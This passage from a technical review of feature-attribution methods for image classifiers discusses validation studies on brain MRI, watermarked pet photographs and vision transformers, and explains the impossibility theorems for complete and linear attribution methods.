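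In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) changed what the network had to predict and left the images unaltered, using data from 45,760 people. The volume of one brain region depends partly on head size and age, so a network could estimate it from the rest of the brain. They therefore used a statistical model to subtract the part of each measurement that other regions could predict. When they hid the target region, the networks' R² for the corrected value fell to about zero.

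On these tasks, SmoothGrad reliably placed its attribution in the target region. Grad-CAM often missed the region, and common versions of LRP marked large areas outside it. On ImageNet photographs, however, Grad-CAM and LRP did well, and SmoothGrad did worse than both. Siegel and colleagues conclude that developers had tuned some methods to photographs and that attribution methods need separate validation in each field.

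Their correction is incomplete, though. Suppose a region's volume is v = l + g, where l is specific to that region and g is common to the whole brain. The network has to predict l, which equals v − g. The other regions provide information only about g, so hiding the target region destroys the prediction. But when the target region is visible, the network can use the other regions to estimate g and subtract it. Attribution to those regions could then be correct, although the study counts it as false. Hiding everything except the target region would show how much the network depends on the rest. The reversal on ImageNet has a similar weakness if the correct answer there is the object, because a classifier may also use the background.

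### Conspicuous features

The target in a pop-out display is conspicuous by design, so an attribution method that simply marks conspicuous regions would find it every time. In photographs, the same method would mark the most eye-catching region, whether or not the classifier relied on it.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. In one training set, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it gave no information about the class. A third set had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each set and made maps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark.

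All five attribution methods gave the watermark's area about twice the image's average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio of the area's attribution to the image's average. Between the first two training sets, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2–3% of that variation. An edge detector behaved much like the attribution methods.

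Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mainly on how conspicuous a feature is, rather than on what the network has learned. Part of the result has another explanation, which is that a network can respond to a watermark it never saw in training. The networks trained without watermarks ranked a random dog above a random cat 90% of the time on clean photographs, but only 85% of the time when watermarks were more common on dogs. The watermark therefore changed their outputs, so a faithful map should mark it.

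The results for networks trained on uninformative watermarks are harder to dismiss, because watermarks barely affected those networks' accuracy. But accuracy is a coarse measure of how strongly a network responds to a watermark. The researchers had every test photograph with and without the watermark, so they could have measured this response from the difference between the network's two outputs. Comparing the maps with that difference would directly test the maps' faithfulness.

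When the researchers reversed the colour coding, storing white as 0 and black as 1, the pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same. But the watermark now lowered the area's share of attribution for gradient-based SHAP and one version of LRP, and for Integrated Gradients with two of the three training sets. One would expect this of methods that measure from zero, because a bright watermark is far from zero under the usual coding and close to it under the reversed one.

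Their warning also applies to benchmarks with planted features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses MRI slices with three to five artificial lesions each. The lesions are compact in one class and irregular in the other, and the lesion pixels are the ground truth. A filter that marked every lesion could score well without using any information about the classifier. The zero control in the test protocol would expose such a filter, because the filter's response would rise with contrast even for a feature that the classifier cannot detect.

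### A different network

A ranking of attribution methods may not carry over from one network to another, even on the same photographs. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 methods to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the convolutional ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers or hybrids. They used the pointing game to rank the ten methods that worked on every network, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and the transformer EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17.

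The next table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients that SmoothGrad averages. "Peak" is the pointing-game score. "Share" is the fraction of attribution inside the object's exact outline. Random maps would score about 0.61 on Peak and 0.18 on Share.

| Method and score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, peak | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
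| Grad-CAM, share | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad, peak | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| VarGrad, share | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM does worse than chance on EfficientViT-B2 by the first score. Nishankar and colleagues blame the network's form of attention, which lets every cell in the last layer draw on the whole image and so weakens the link between a cell and its location. Because the standard is the object, greater reliance on the background could instead explain the low score. But VarGrad's share hardly differs between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, so reliance on the background is probably not the whole reason. The networks also differ in size, and the study could not separate the effect of size from that of design.

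Few of the controlled experiments tested transformers. Siegel and colleagues left them out because of the cost. Domeniconi and colleagues included one, Swin-Tiny, but they placed their shapes on drawings and did not vary the contrast by degrees. A limited literature search found no study that varied one feature in photographs by set amounts and compared a transformer's attribution maps with the model's measured response.

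### The impossibility theorems

More experiments would not remove every obstacle. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what a user can infer from one map. It applies to methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the output for the image minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if a model just adds up separate functions of its features, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

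Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of feature values the user is asking about. An all-black baseline normally does, unless the pixel is nearly black. Finally, the theorem assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

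A one-dimensional example shows how the proof works. Suppose a model's only input is the contrast c, the image has c = 0.5, and the baseline is c = 0. The user wants to know how the model's output f(c) behaves between 0.4 and 0.6. Completeness requires the score to equal f(0.5) − f(0), so the same score is compatible with any behaviour near 0.5, as long as f changes elsewhere to reach the required value at 0.

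| Model | Output from 0.4 to 0.6 | Output at 0 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | c (rises) | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 (flat) | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 − c (falls) | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | c (rises) | 0.5 | 0 |

A straight line joins each model's output at 0 to its output at 0.4. Models A, B and C get the same score even though they respond differently to a small increase in contrast, and models A and D get different scores even though they are identical near the image. For a model with many features, the proof adds up one such function per feature, and linearity ensures that each keeps its score.

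Now take any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides whether the output rises or falls. Let p be its probability of being right for the rising model on which it does worst, and q the same for falling models. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. This limit does not apply to the plain gradient for small enough changes, because the gradient measures the slope at the image and does not depend on the baseline.

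This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attribution predicted the effect on the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also did little better than guessing on these images, so the theorem cannot be the only reason for the poor results. One pixel may have too little effect to predict, and the experiment does not show how well the methods would predict the effect of changing a whole object or a bar.

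The scores are still correct despite the theorem. In models A, B and C, 0.5 is the total contribution of the contrast, but it does not predict the effect of small changes.

A contrast series avoids the limit because it contains several maps. When contrast rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.55 for model A, stays at 0.5 for B and falls from 0.55 to 0.45 for C. But these changes equal the changes in the models' outputs, so running each model at both contrasts gives the same information without any map.

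Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct querying. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε when the feature rises by up to δ. With n random values of the feature, the probability of finding the effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 92%. For ten features that may interact, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the number of runs rises to about 20,000. Direct querying therefore takes few runs for one feature that the user can name and adjust, but many for a search through a large set of features.

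Passing a test on a contrast series shows that a method correctly captured one network's response to one feature, in one setting and at the contrasts tested. Even if a complete and linear method passes every test on synthetic displays, a single map of a photograph is not guaranteed to show what a small edit would do. The user has to make the edit and run the classifier again to find out.
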